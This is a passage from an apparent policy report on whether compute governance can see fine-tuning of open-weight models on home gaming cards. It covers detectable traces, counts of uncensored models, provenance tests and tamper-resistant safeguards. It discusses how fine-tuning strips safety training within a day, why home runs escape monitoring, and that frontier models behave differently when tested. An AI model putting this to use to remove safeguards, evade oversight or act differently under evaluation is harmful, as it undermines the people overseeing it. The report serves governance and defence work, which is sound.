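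The company could still act on a tip. If the police traced a harmful model to an account, billing records could show who had rented a card on the days in question. Heim and colleagues see such later investigations as one of the main reasons to keep records. The records' value depends on whether the name on the account is real, so the identity checks in the 2024 proposal would have mattered even for small customers.

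#### Marketplaces for gaming cards

Some marketplaces, such as Vast.ai, let private owners rent out their gaming cards to strangers. The rented card may be the same model that a hobbyist would buy, in a PC in someone's home. A cloud company has both the customer's account and payment details and the machine, but here the marketplace has the details and the owner has the machine. The owner may be technically able to look at the customer's files but usually doesn't know who the customer is.

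Identity checks differ between marketplaces, and an email address and a means of payment are often enough to start. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres, including linked ones that share work and copy data as a single system. Unrelated PCs in private homes do not obviously match that description, even though a popular marketplace could offer the 2,300 or so RTX 4090s needed to reach 12 million points on the export score.

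### Would stricter checks send people home?

If cloud companies checked everyone who rented even a single card, some customers might buy their own. Egan and Heim saw a related danger with large developers. They argued that the United States benefits when developers rent from American cloud companies, because those companies are subject to American law.

Few people would buy their own hardware just to avoid showing a passport to a cloud provider. Two top gaming cards at $2,500 each cost as much as renting an H100 for 2,500 hours at $2 an hour, which is enough for more than 800 example runs. People who already own the cards, however, can train at home for less than it costs to rent. A day's training at around 600 watts uses roughly 14 kilowatt-hours, or about $3 of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Someone with something to hide would also be more willing than a student to pay for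 the cards.

No study cited here measures whether checks move individuals from rented to owned machines. The nearest evidence concerns companies that moved the other way, from buying chips to renting them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese firms that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared able to rent them abroad. Demand for the chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. Users with a strong motive will evidently switch between owning and renting when a rule covers only one of them. But these were large companies with a lot of money at stake, so the case is weak evidence of how many hobbyists would switch.

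Banking offers a second comparison. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, as Egan and Heim recount. Reports then rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid them. The rules yielded more information about most people but also led some others to stay away.

How many people could avoid the cloud depends on which model they want to fine-tune. Someone with two gaming cards can fine-tune a 70B model without it. Most people who want to fine-tune Kimi K3 will have to rent computing power, and checks on managed services would be harder for them to avoid.

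## What traces does fine-tuning at home leave outside the chip and the cloud?

Someone who fine-tunes a 70B model on two gaming cards at home leaves a purchase record, a large download and about 14 kWh of electricity use. Millions of gamers leave much the same records, so none of these would lead an investigator to the run. Publishing the finished model reveals far more, because others can then count it, test it and often work out which base model it came from.

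### Buying the cards

The shop and the buyer's bank have records of who bought the cards, but the purchase is an ordinary one. Peddie (2026), in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, estimates that manufacturers shipped 12.5 million graphics cards for PCs between April and June 2026. Peddie's earlier reports give 11.8 million for the first quarter of 2026, 11.5 million for the last quarter of 2025 and 12.0 million for the third quarter of 2025, for a total of 47.8 million in a year. These figures are approximate. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) points out that they count cards shipped, not cards sold, and the 10% rise in Peddie's headline doesn't match the 11.8 million reported for the previous quarter.

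Most of these cards have too little memory for the example run. The best public guide to what people own is a monthly survey of users of Steam, the main online shop for PC games. According to IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), 2.32% of users had 24 GB of graphics memory in November 2026, down 3.08 percentage points from October. Gamers can't have got rid of more than half of their 24 GB cards in a month, so the figure is not very reliable. One reason, suggested by HotHardware's *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story*, is that the survey may sometimes count a computer's main memory as graphics memory.

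The survey's figures for individual cards point to a lower share. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 begins 2026* (2026) lists the 30 most common cards in December 2025. None has 24 GB or more, and the last card on the list has a share of 0.81%. Lilly's *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey* gives the 32 GB RTX 5090 a share of 0.36% in November 2025. Gamers also use several 24 GB models, so 1 to 2% is a reasonable guess for all cards with at least 24 GB.

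Converting that share into a number of cards takes another guess, which puts the number with enough memory between about 1 million and 4 million. The low end is 1% of Nvidia's 100 million RTX machines, and the high end is 2% of the 193 million graphics cards that Peddie expects to be in use by 2030. Fewer machines could do the example run, because it needs two cards in one computer.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a single buyer stockpiling consumer cards would become easier to notice as its share of the market grew. It also predicts that malicious actors will still be able to get the small amounts of computing that consumer cards provide.

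Watching total sales would not help much either. Peddie reports that sales of high-end cards jumped in the second quarter of 2026 even though prices were rising, and suggests that people were buying before prices rose further. A regulator could easily have mistaken that jump for a sign of home AI training.

Large amounts of main memory are more distinctive. In the November 2026 survey, 79% of Steam users had either 16 or 32 GB, so a gamer who buys 256 GB is unusual. But video editors and engineers also buy that much. The example run doesn't need it, and among people who fine-tune at home, only those who offload larger models do.

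### What share of AI computing do gaming cards represent?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips have a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the estimate to 8 January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip's capacity in H100-equivalents is its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100, and the data cover dedicated AI chips.

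Gaming cards would add modestly to that total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s. At that ratio, 1 to 4 million capable cards equal between 330,000 and 1.3 million H100s, or roughly 2 to 9% of Epoch AI's figure. Their actual contribution to AI is surely much smaller, because most of them are usually rendering games or switched off.

The share is probably also falling. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while graphics card shipments stayed at around 12 million a quarter.

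The two cards used in the example run have about two-thirds of the computing power of an H100, or one part in 22 million of the world's total. That is too small to show up in any estimate of the total. Epoch AI says that most of its chip sales figures are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so even all the capable gaming cards in the world could fall within the margin of error.

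Inspectors enforcing an international agreement would face a similar problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a small fraction of all AI computing could fall within the margin of error of their methods. It adds that if an agreement covered groups of only tens of AI chips, inspectors would have to make sure nobody was secretly assembling 100 gaming cards. Most proposals avoid this by leaving out consumer hardware, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* notes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agreements that rely on controlling hardware, also leaves it out and does not settle whether consumer cards could be used to break such an agreement.

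### Downloading the weights

A 70B model is a 140 GB download in 16-bit form, or about 36 GB if the owner finds a copy already compressed to 4 bits. At 100 megabits per second, the larger file takes a little over three hours and the smaller one about 50 minutes.

Households use this much data for other reasons. If an hour of 4K video uses 7 GB, downloading the 16-bit model takes as much data as 20 hours of viewing, and the 4-bit version as much as about five. In a home that uses 600 GB a month, the 16-bit download would be just under a quarter of the total. Some PC games take up more than 100 GB, so a gamer might download as much after buying one.

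The internet provider can see how much data arrived and usually which site sent it. The connection is normally encrypted, so the provider can't see which file the user downloaded. The hosting site's operator knows which file the site sent and may know which account requested it.

That record is of little use for finding suspects. Casper and colleagues report that people and programs download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Some of these are repeat downloads, and many downloaders probably only want to run the model. The record could still help confirm a suspicion about a particular person, for example by showing that they downloaded the base model a week before an altered version appeared.

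The training text leaves even less of a trace. Ten million tokens take up roughly 40 MB, about as much as a dozen phone photos. The training itself can be done offline.

### Drawing the power

The table compares the run's 14 kWh with other uses of electricity. The gaming and car-charging figures assume typical equipment, and the last row uses Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for a cluster of 20,000 H100s.

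| Use | Power | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example run | 0.6 kW | 23 hours | 14 kWh |
| Playing games four hours a day for a week | 0.5 kW | 28 hours | 14 kWh |
| Charging an electric car at home | 7 kW | 2 hours | 14 kWh |
| Cluster of 20,000 H100s | 25,000 kW | 23 hours | 575,000 kWh |

The cluster draws over 40,000 times as much power as the home computer. An electricity company has to plan for a customer of that size, and may have to build new lines and substations. The home computer draws less power than a single modern AI chip, which uses around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI.

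Even large installations are not always well documented. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that companies own about 80% of the computing power in its dataset, and notes that they are less likely than public bodies to publish details of their systems. But an investigator who suspects that a large data centre exists can look for its power supply, while fine-tuning at home leaves no comparable trace.

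A smart meter that records electricity use every half hour would show somewhat more than a monthly bill. Training draws power steadily for almost a day, whereas people who play games take breaks to eat and sleep. Someone who needed ten attempts to get the settings right would produce this pattern ten times. The electricity company still could not identify the cause from the readings, because a small heater or a computer rendering a film could produce the same pattern.

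### Why searching every owner would not work

Suppose someone combined all these signals into a very good detector, and a government used it on every owner of a gaming card. In this invented example, there are 50 million cards, each with a different owner, and 500 of the owners are doing a fine-tuning run that the government has good reason to worry about. The detector correctly classifies 99% of these owners and 99% of the others.

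correct flags = 500 × 99% = 495

false flags = 49,999,500 × 1% ≈ 500,000

The government would find all but five of the runs it was looking for. It would also flag about 500,000 innocent people, and because the runs are so rare, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent owner in 100,000, a thousandth of the rate the example assumes.

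The same detector would be much more useful to investigators who already had other evidence. The table shows how a flag's reliability depends on whom they test.

| Whom investigators test | Share doing a run of concern | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Every owner | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| A group narrowed down by other evidence | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| A named suspect, as likely guilty as not | 1 in 2 | 99% |

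So the example is an argument against using this detector for mass searches, but the detector could still help police test a suspect. If they had traced a harmful model to one of two people, a flag would be strong evidence.

A real detector would also do worse than the one in the example. Downloads and electricity use don't show why someone is training a model, so the detector would flag a student's harmless run, and repeat tests would not clear the student.

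### What becomes visible when someone publishes a model

Published models are easier to trace because their makers usually want people to find them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safety behaviour. The researchers searched for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. This gave them 17,727 candidates, which they sorted with GPT-5.

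| What the repository contained | Number |
|---|---|
| Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Altered models merged with other models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

The count covers January 2024 to early March 2026. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, and 61% of them had published only one. New originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a tool that automates the work appeared in November 2025.

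10a Labs cites two earlier studies with totals of the same order of magnitude. One profiled 8,608 such models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The other identified about 11,000 by analysing the connections between models. The three studies used different methods and covered different periods, so the differences between their totals don't measure growth.

All of these numbers are rough. 10a Labs did not have people check GPT-5's decisions, and did not measure how many models it misclassified or missed. A search for telltale words also finds mainly models whose makers advertise the changes they made. The count probably leaves out altered models with innocent names and those published on other sites.

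The figures also don't count fine-tuning at home, because a repository doesn't show whether its owner used a gaming card or a rented one, and some of the methods in the study edit a model's weights directly without any training. About 41% of the entries have 3 to 8 billion weights, far fewer than the 70 billion of the model in the example run. Many of these would have needed only one ordinary gaming card.

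Software built on the models can give some idea of their purpose. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an altered model. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, for example because they were designed for fraud or for writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous because people could use them for lawful or harmful purposes. The researchers conclude that application descriptions give more information about how people use these models than the models' own pages do.

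#### What happens when a site removes a model

Hosting sites take models down, but Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify models that break their rules. A site may receive thousands of new models a day, and testing each one properly takes time and computing power.

Removing the original model often makes little difference, because other people have already copied it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, and these copies are easier to run on home computers. Other accounts had made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals.

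The copying is much more concentrated than the altering. Three accounts had made 52% of all the compressed copies. One of them, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. They don't say whether the site or the owner removed it. They report that its models survive as copies elsewhere, but don't say how many.

### Tracing a model to its base

Publishers often name the base model that an altered model came from. In the data from 10a Labs, the origin of the base model was unclear for only 6.3% of repositories. An adapter published on its own is especially easy to trace, because it is useless without the base model it modifies.

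If the publisher doesn't say which base model it fine-tuned, or lies about it, statistical tests can provide evidence. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that works because fine-tuning leaves most of a model's behaviour unchanged. The test compares the outputs of the suspect model and the possible base model, and checks whether they are more alike than the outputs of unrelated models usually are. It needs only the models' answers, so it also works on a model offered as an online service without released weights.

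They tried the test on more than 600 models. When it identified one model as derived from another, it was right 90 to 95% of the time, and it found 80 to 90% of the models that were derived from another. These are good results for an investigator with a particular model in mind. The largest model they tested had 4 billion weights, though, so they did not show that the test works equally well on a 70B model.

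Accuracy could also suffer if the model behaves differently in use. *Stemma* (2026) argues that tests based on particular answers become less reliable when someone changes a model's instructions, the way it runs or its training. Its proposed method reduces each answer to one of a fixed set of choices, then compares the inputs that lead each model to each choice. The paper reports that this separates related from unrelated models more consistently than earlier methods.

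Investigators who have the models' weights can compare them directly. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone. Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping a whole site such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. The methods also have trouble with models that combine several parents, models trained to imitate another model's answers, and models whose origins someone has tried to hide.

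A developer could make a model easier to trace by building a hidden mark, or watermark, into it before release. But according to Casper and colleagues, ordinary changes such as quantization and fine-tuning can make existing watermarks undetectable, and the example run depends on both. They also reviewed the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded open-weight models of 2025 and found no mention of watermarks or other ways to trace a model.

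Even a perfect test would identify only the base model, not who altered it or where. If the base model was popular, thousands of people could have altered it.

### Models that stay private

None of these methods can find a model that never leaves its owner's computer, because outsiders have no page to count, no file to compare and no way to ask the model questions.

The owner may still use the model on other people, for example by sending them phishing emails. The tests for tracing a model require asking it a set of questions, but someone who receives such an email has only the text. Some watermarks are in the text itself, but Casper and colleagues note that many of these depend on the program that runs the model, so anyone who controls that program can switch them off.

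Police may learn much more if they seize the computer, though they would first need a lead, such as a complaint from a victim or a message in which the owner described the model. The base model, the adapter and the training text would together take up less than 40 GB. If the files were still there and readable, they would identify the model and give strong evidence of what the owner wanted it to do, without any information from the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* takes a similar view of small-scale misuse, arguing that governments could not practically recall the consumer cards people already own and would have to rely on intelligence agencies and the police whether or not they restricted new ones.

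## What could be done about fine-tuning that monitoring does not see?

Governments could rely on measures that work whether or not anyone sees the training. Some apply to the base model before its developer publishes it, some to the sites that distribute altered copies, and some at the point where someone tries to use a model to do harm. Governments could also extend monitoring to home computers, but this would reveal little about fine-tuning at home and would burden millions of people who only play games.

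### Extending monitoring to home machines

A government could lower the compute threshold, count memory as well as speed, register gaming cards, or make the cards report how they are used. The table shows what each change would reveal about three fine-tuning runs, each on 10 million tokens. The thresholds are hypothetical and low enough to cover at least one of the runs.

| Change | 70B adapter on two 24 GB cards (example run) | 90B, all weights, on one 24 GB card | DeepSeek-V3 adapter on a high-memory server | Works with cards already sold? |
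|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^18 FLOP | Only if the owner reports it | Only if the owner reports it | Only if the owner reports it | Yes |
| Threshold of 40 GB of GPU memory | Covers the machine | Misses it | Covers the machine | Yes |
| Threshold of 500 GB of main memory | Misses it | Misses it | Covers the machine | Yes |
| Register of cards with 24 GB or more | Shows the owner, not the run | Shows the owner, not the run | Shows the owner, not the run | Only if owners come forward |
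| Compulsory reporting firmware | Probably shows training | Probably shows training | Shows part of the work | Mostly not |

A threshold that covered these runs would have to be about 10,000 times lower than the lowest one in the draft treaty, which is 10^22 FLOP. The lower threshold would cost card makers nothing and would apply to old cards immediately, because the duty to report falls on the person training the model. But the regulator would learn only about the runs people chose to report, and someone building a tool for fraud would not report theirs.

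Scher and colleagues allow for changes to their thresholds, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. These are good reasons to lower a limit on training new models, but weaker reasons to go down to 10^18 FLOP, since a model fine-tuned with that little compute gets nearly all its capability from the base model.

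An inspector can easily check GPU memory in the card's specifications. A 40 GB threshold would cover the two cards in the example run, but the owner could remove one and keep the frozen weights in main memory. A threshold on main memory would cover the server used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3, but it would also require the owners of many database servers to register machines that have nothing to do with AI.

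#### Registering the cards

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering high-performance chips at the factory. A central database would record each chip's serial number, owners, declared use and transfers, and customs officers would seize undeclared chips. The aim is to find hidden clusters, but a government could set the performance threshold for registration low enough to include gaming cards.

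Cards with at least 24 GB seem to make up 1 to 2% of cards in use. If their share of sales is the same, shops would have to register roughly 500,000 to 1 million of them a year. Private sellers would also have to report every resale.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a lighter check, in which distributors would have to document that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. This might expose someone buying thousands of cards through a front company, but it would not flag a person who buys two, because that person is an ordinary consumer.

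#### Making the cards report

Firmware, the software built into a graphics card, could in principle report that the card was training a model. This reporting would work less well for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, because the server's main processor does much of the calculation. A fine-tuning run that used MeZO, which has no backward pass, could look like ordinary use of a finished model.

For consumer graphics cards to report how they are used, makers would have to add protected hardware to new cards, and owners would have to let the cards send the reports. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use. The paper tests an alternative that gives cards demanding calculations and memory tasks and measures the effect on their timing and utilisation. The measurements worked even in noisy settings, but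 a home user would still have to connect the card and take part.

According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), chipmakers can add location reporting and similar mechanisms to existing chips only if the chips already have suitable firmware. The gap in monitoring therefore lasts as long as the old chips remain useful. Nobody knows how long that is for gaming cards. As a rough illustration, suppose 1 to 4 million capable cards are in use today and a tenth of those remaining leave use each year. About half would be left after six or seven years. After twenty years, 12% would be left, which is 120,000 to 480,000 cards, while the example run needs two.

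### Should gaming cards be covered at all?

The main argument for covering gaming cards is that each card can do more every year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* accepts that the best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre cards, and are arguably better value. The open-weight models that fit on gaming cards also keep improving. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore asks how governments could build an "Off Switch" for dangerous AI activities if consumer hardware turned out to be enough for them. This is a reason to plan how to cover gaming cards, but not necessarily to cover them now.

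The most common objection is privacy, which was one of Sastry and colleagues' reasons for excluding consumer hardware. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says minimally invasive monitoring is likely to be more feasible politically, because people worry about privacy and authoritarian rule. Even Scher and colleagues, who want much stricter control of AI than any government has adopted, list "some pathways for authoritarian risk" among the drawbacks of their proposed treaty, though they think the current course carries more of that risk.

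False alarms are a practical problem even for a government that nobody distrusts, because fine-tuning runs of concern are so rare that nearly all the hardware owners a detector flagged would be innocent.

Competition between makers would also be a problem, because many buyers would avoid cards that reported on their owners if another company sold cards that did not. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a country able to make its own chips could start producing them without the required controls. It concludes that the benefits of restricting consumer cards would probably not justify the administrative cost and the harm to trade and access. For governments that still want to act, it suggests encouraging makers to sell most cards in a limited form, like game consoles, which make it difficult to run arbitrary software. A small tax on more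 general cards could encourage this. Gamers would hardly notice the tax, but students and small AI companies would pay more.

The same paper accepts that criminals could fine-tune models on consumer cards, but its case for exempting gaming cards assumes that secure hardware will keep the weights of powerful models out of their reach. That assumption could hold for closed models, but it cannot hold for powerful models whose weights have been published, so the safety of exempting gaming cards depends partly on what developers release.

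### Testing a model as an attacker would change it

The developer of a closed model can test the product customers will use, with its filters and monitoring switched on, but the developer of an open-weight model has to consider what other people could turn the model into.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, set out how this could work. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3. They recommend three steps before release:

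1. The developer attacks its own model, for example by fine-tuning it for harm or editing its weights, to find out how dangerous a skilled team could make it.
2. It compares the result with what people can already do using other models and tools. The difference is the release's marginal risk.
3. It releases the weights in full if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, restricts or stages the release if the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, and suspends the release if the model crosses a "red line", such as a specified level of biological risk.

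The tests have to assume a strong attacker even if the developer mainly worries about weak ones. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who cannot modify a model, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams and well-funded organisations. Someone fine-tuning at home would usually be in the second group. But once a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can download it without any skill.

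OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss-120b is an example of the first step. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Participants had already discussed the idea of such tests at an April 2024 workshop held by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers. The group's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* reports a suggestion that open models should have to meet a higher standard in safety tests than closed ones, because developers can do so little about an open model after release.

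Such tests can miss weaknesses, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed, and a method that appears a year later may work on the same weights. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly behave differently when tested. They want outside auditors to have full access to the weights, which would also reduce the problem of developers judging their own products.

If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one published, the comparison in step 2 can make every release look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. Tse and colleagues recognise this and recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. A single developer cannot do much about that trend, though, because the comparison includes everyone else's releases.

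#### Releasing in stages

A developer that is unsure about releasing a model can open access gradually. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time to use a model that could turn software fixes into working attacks. Tse and colleagues present this as good practice, but Z.ai helped write the framework. They also do not report any results from attempts to fine-tune GLM-5.3 for harm.

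Fine-tuning can be one of the stages before open release. Casper and colleagues note that a developer can let customers fine-tune a closed model on its servers, as in the managed service described earlier, and watch what they try to make it do.

There are also technical options between publishing a model and withholding it, but most are not ready. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server, so that nobody could run the model without the server. However, attackers can already reconstruct small hidden parts of small models, and constantly exchanging data with the server slows the model down. Another option is to publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. According to Casper and colleagues, existing tools can do this for models with tens of millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of a 70B model.

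### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Fine-tuning draws mostly on knowledge from pre-training, so expertise in a dangerous subject should be hard to add by fine-tuning if the pre-training data left that subject out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without texts related to biological threats.

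Their filter first searched every document for terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. More than 90% of documents passed this stage. A small classifier then determined which of the rest to remove, so that ordinary articles that happened to mention pathogens could stay. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training the model. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the pre-training documents.

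The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for knowledge about biological weapons. They had to improve the test first, because a model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer. On the improved versions, the filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one, and in one format they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

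O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of biology text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pre-training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful subjects. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopaedia text, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same training.

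#### How much protection is that?

By the 6ND rule, the attack took about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, three times as many as the example run. One gaming card running at the speed assumed earlier could do this in about three days. The researchers used two data-centre GPUs for 17 hours, which would cost less than $70 at $2 per GPU-hour. A lack of computing power would therefore not stop a home user from going further than the researchers did.

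O'Brien and colleagues also argue that good training data may be the real obstacle, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues, a group that includes O'Brien, are less sure that data would be a meaningful barrier. The size of the barrier probably depends on the subject, since someone who wanted a model to write malware could find far more suitable text than someone interested in a rare pathogen.

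The filtered models could also use the answer to a question without further training when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a scientific abstract containing it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by access to the text. The researchers observe that a person who can search for the text could also read it without the model's help. A model might still be better than a novice at finding and explaining the right paper, and Casper and colleagues say that nobody has properly tested how much a lack of background knowledge hinders a large model in that search.

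The experiment covered one subject, and its models were small, could not hold a conversation, and were weaker than other open models of their size. It is unclear whether the result carries over to large commercial models. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, but developers publish too few details of their filters for a proper comparison.

A home user could still remove the refusals of a model trained on filtered data, but the model would have less harmful information to give. Filtering suits some dangers better than others. In cybersecurity, it may be impossible to remove the knowledge attackers need and keep what defenders need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering promising for open-weight models but lists high costs, filtering errors and reduced data quality as drawbacks. *Shaping capabilities with token-level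 data filtering* (2026) says most frontier developers already do some basic filtering.

### Safeguards that are meant to survive fine-tuning

Other researchers have tried to protect models after pre-training. One family of methods repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. Another, called unlearning, is meant to erase knowledge that the model already has.

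Developers have often reported that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best withstood only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. At the batch size O'Brien and colleagues used, 300 steps cover about 10 million tokens, as much text as the example run. Someone with two gaming cards would need about a day to overcome a safeguard of that strength. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

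One likely reason for the gap is that developers train each defence against a narrow set of attacks, and outsiders try different ones. Another is that training a model after it has learned dangerous knowledge may make that knowledge harder to reach without removing it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of leading unlearning methods.

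Researchers used to choose their own attacks and measures, so their results were hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine attacks, and found current defences "largely unsuccessful under systematic stress testing". It also found no simple rule for which models without added defences resist best. Whether a base model or a finished assistant resisted better depended on the model family.

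A newer approach is to train certain abilities into separate parts of the model, which the developer can leave out of the published version. This is more like data filtering than unlearning, because the public would never receive those weights. So far researchers have shown it only at small scale.

Partial protection may still be somewhat useful. A safeguard that survives harmless fine-tuning would help someone who trains a model on recipes and does not want it to start answering dangerous questions. It might also deter people with little skill or patience, unless someone had already published an altered version of the model.

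### What hosting sites could do

Hosting sites can act only on altered models that people publish. Partnership on AI suggests voluntary measures for these sites, such as setting clear rules for the models they host and enforcing those rules against models built to make abusive images. Tse and colleagues go further, counting identity checks and monitoring at distribution platforms among the main controls left after an open release. They also report that China's cybersecurity standards committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and warn users about the risks.

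The law could require a site that hosts models to verify the identity of people who upload them, make uploaders name the base model, or remove models advertised for crime. The last requirement is the easiest to justify. A duty to remove every model that does not refuse harmful requests would affect many people with lawful projects. Harmless fine-tuning also sometimes weakens refusals by accident, so a test of the model's behaviour could not show what its maker intended.

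Rules aimed at the busiest accounts might achieve more than testing every upload, because three accounts made about half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. Without those accounts, such copies would be harder to find for a while. But other users could make replacements, and strict rules on one site would push some users to sites with weaker rules.

Licence terms are a poor substitute for monitoring. Tse and colleagues point out that the restrictions on an original model often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version. Even if the terms remained, a person planning fraud would have little reason to obey them.

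### Stopping the harm itself

Most serious harms require more than a model. Somebody who wants to make a virus, for example, may need to order DNA from a company that synthesises it. The company can compare the order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and refuse to fill it if it matches. It can do this without knowing whether the customer got the sequence from a fine-tuned model, a closed model or a textbook.

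Tse and colleagues mention compulsory checks of this kind as one way to make society more resilient to AI misuse. These checks leave a gap if some suppliers do not take part, or if a laboratory has its own synthesis machine. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests building the control into such machines, so that they will not make sequences found in extremely dangerous pathogens. There are far fewer synthesis machines than gaming cards, and a rule about them would not expose what people do on their home computers.

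In cybersecurity, the equivalent is to repair software faster. GLM-5.3 can turn software fixes into attacks, and a shorter wait for updates would leave attackers less time to do this. Open-weight models can help, because defenders can run and adapt them on their own systems without sending sensitive code to another company.

Fraud is harder to stop in this way. A bank can delay an unusual payment and call the customer back. This works against a cloned voice as well as a human impostor, but it will not catch every case. Making synthetic child sexual abuse material is itself harmful, so a social media company that blocks it acts too late to prevent that harm.

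Defences of this kind have to improve as the models do. Tse and colleagues treat the safety of a release as depending partly on the society that receives it, so the same model could be acceptable where defences are strong and too dangerous where they are weak. This is a reasonable account of risk, but it is hard to apply to a file that people in every country can download on the same day.

### Is a delay worth having?

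A sceptic could object that these measures fail once the weights of one capable model are public, because nobody can recall them and enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. If that model is unfiltered and good enough for an attacker's purpose, careful testing of later models does not hinder that attacker.

The objection is right about staged release, which stops protecting once the weights become public. It is only partly right about filtering, because every copy of a filtered model lacks the same knowledge and someone has to add it back. It does not apply to DNA screening or faster software updates, which do not depend on restricting access to the model.

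Even where the objection holds, a delay can be useful if defenders have something specific to do with the time. Two months of early access to a model that finds software flaws could let companies repair the flaws it finds. The same delay would help much less before the release of a better voice-cloning model, because a software update can't fix people's vulnerability to being deceived.

A delay by one developer also achieves less if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, because attackers will use that one. Still, a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot withdraw an open one, which favours waiting when it is unsure what its tests have shown. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of the problem.

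### Control over who trains the base models

Supporters of compute governance can fairly reply that it is meant to cover the large training runs that produce base models, not people fine-tuning at home. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that governing the frontier as it moves is enough, because the organisations with the most compute will have the best models and can use them to build defences before the same capabilities spread through weaker models.

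Open release limits how long that advantage lasts, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, or up to a year for those that fit on a gaming graphics card. Within that time, governments and companies would have to notice a dangerous capability, then build and deploy a defence. Some software fixes are that quick, but a new law on DNA synthesis would probably take longer.

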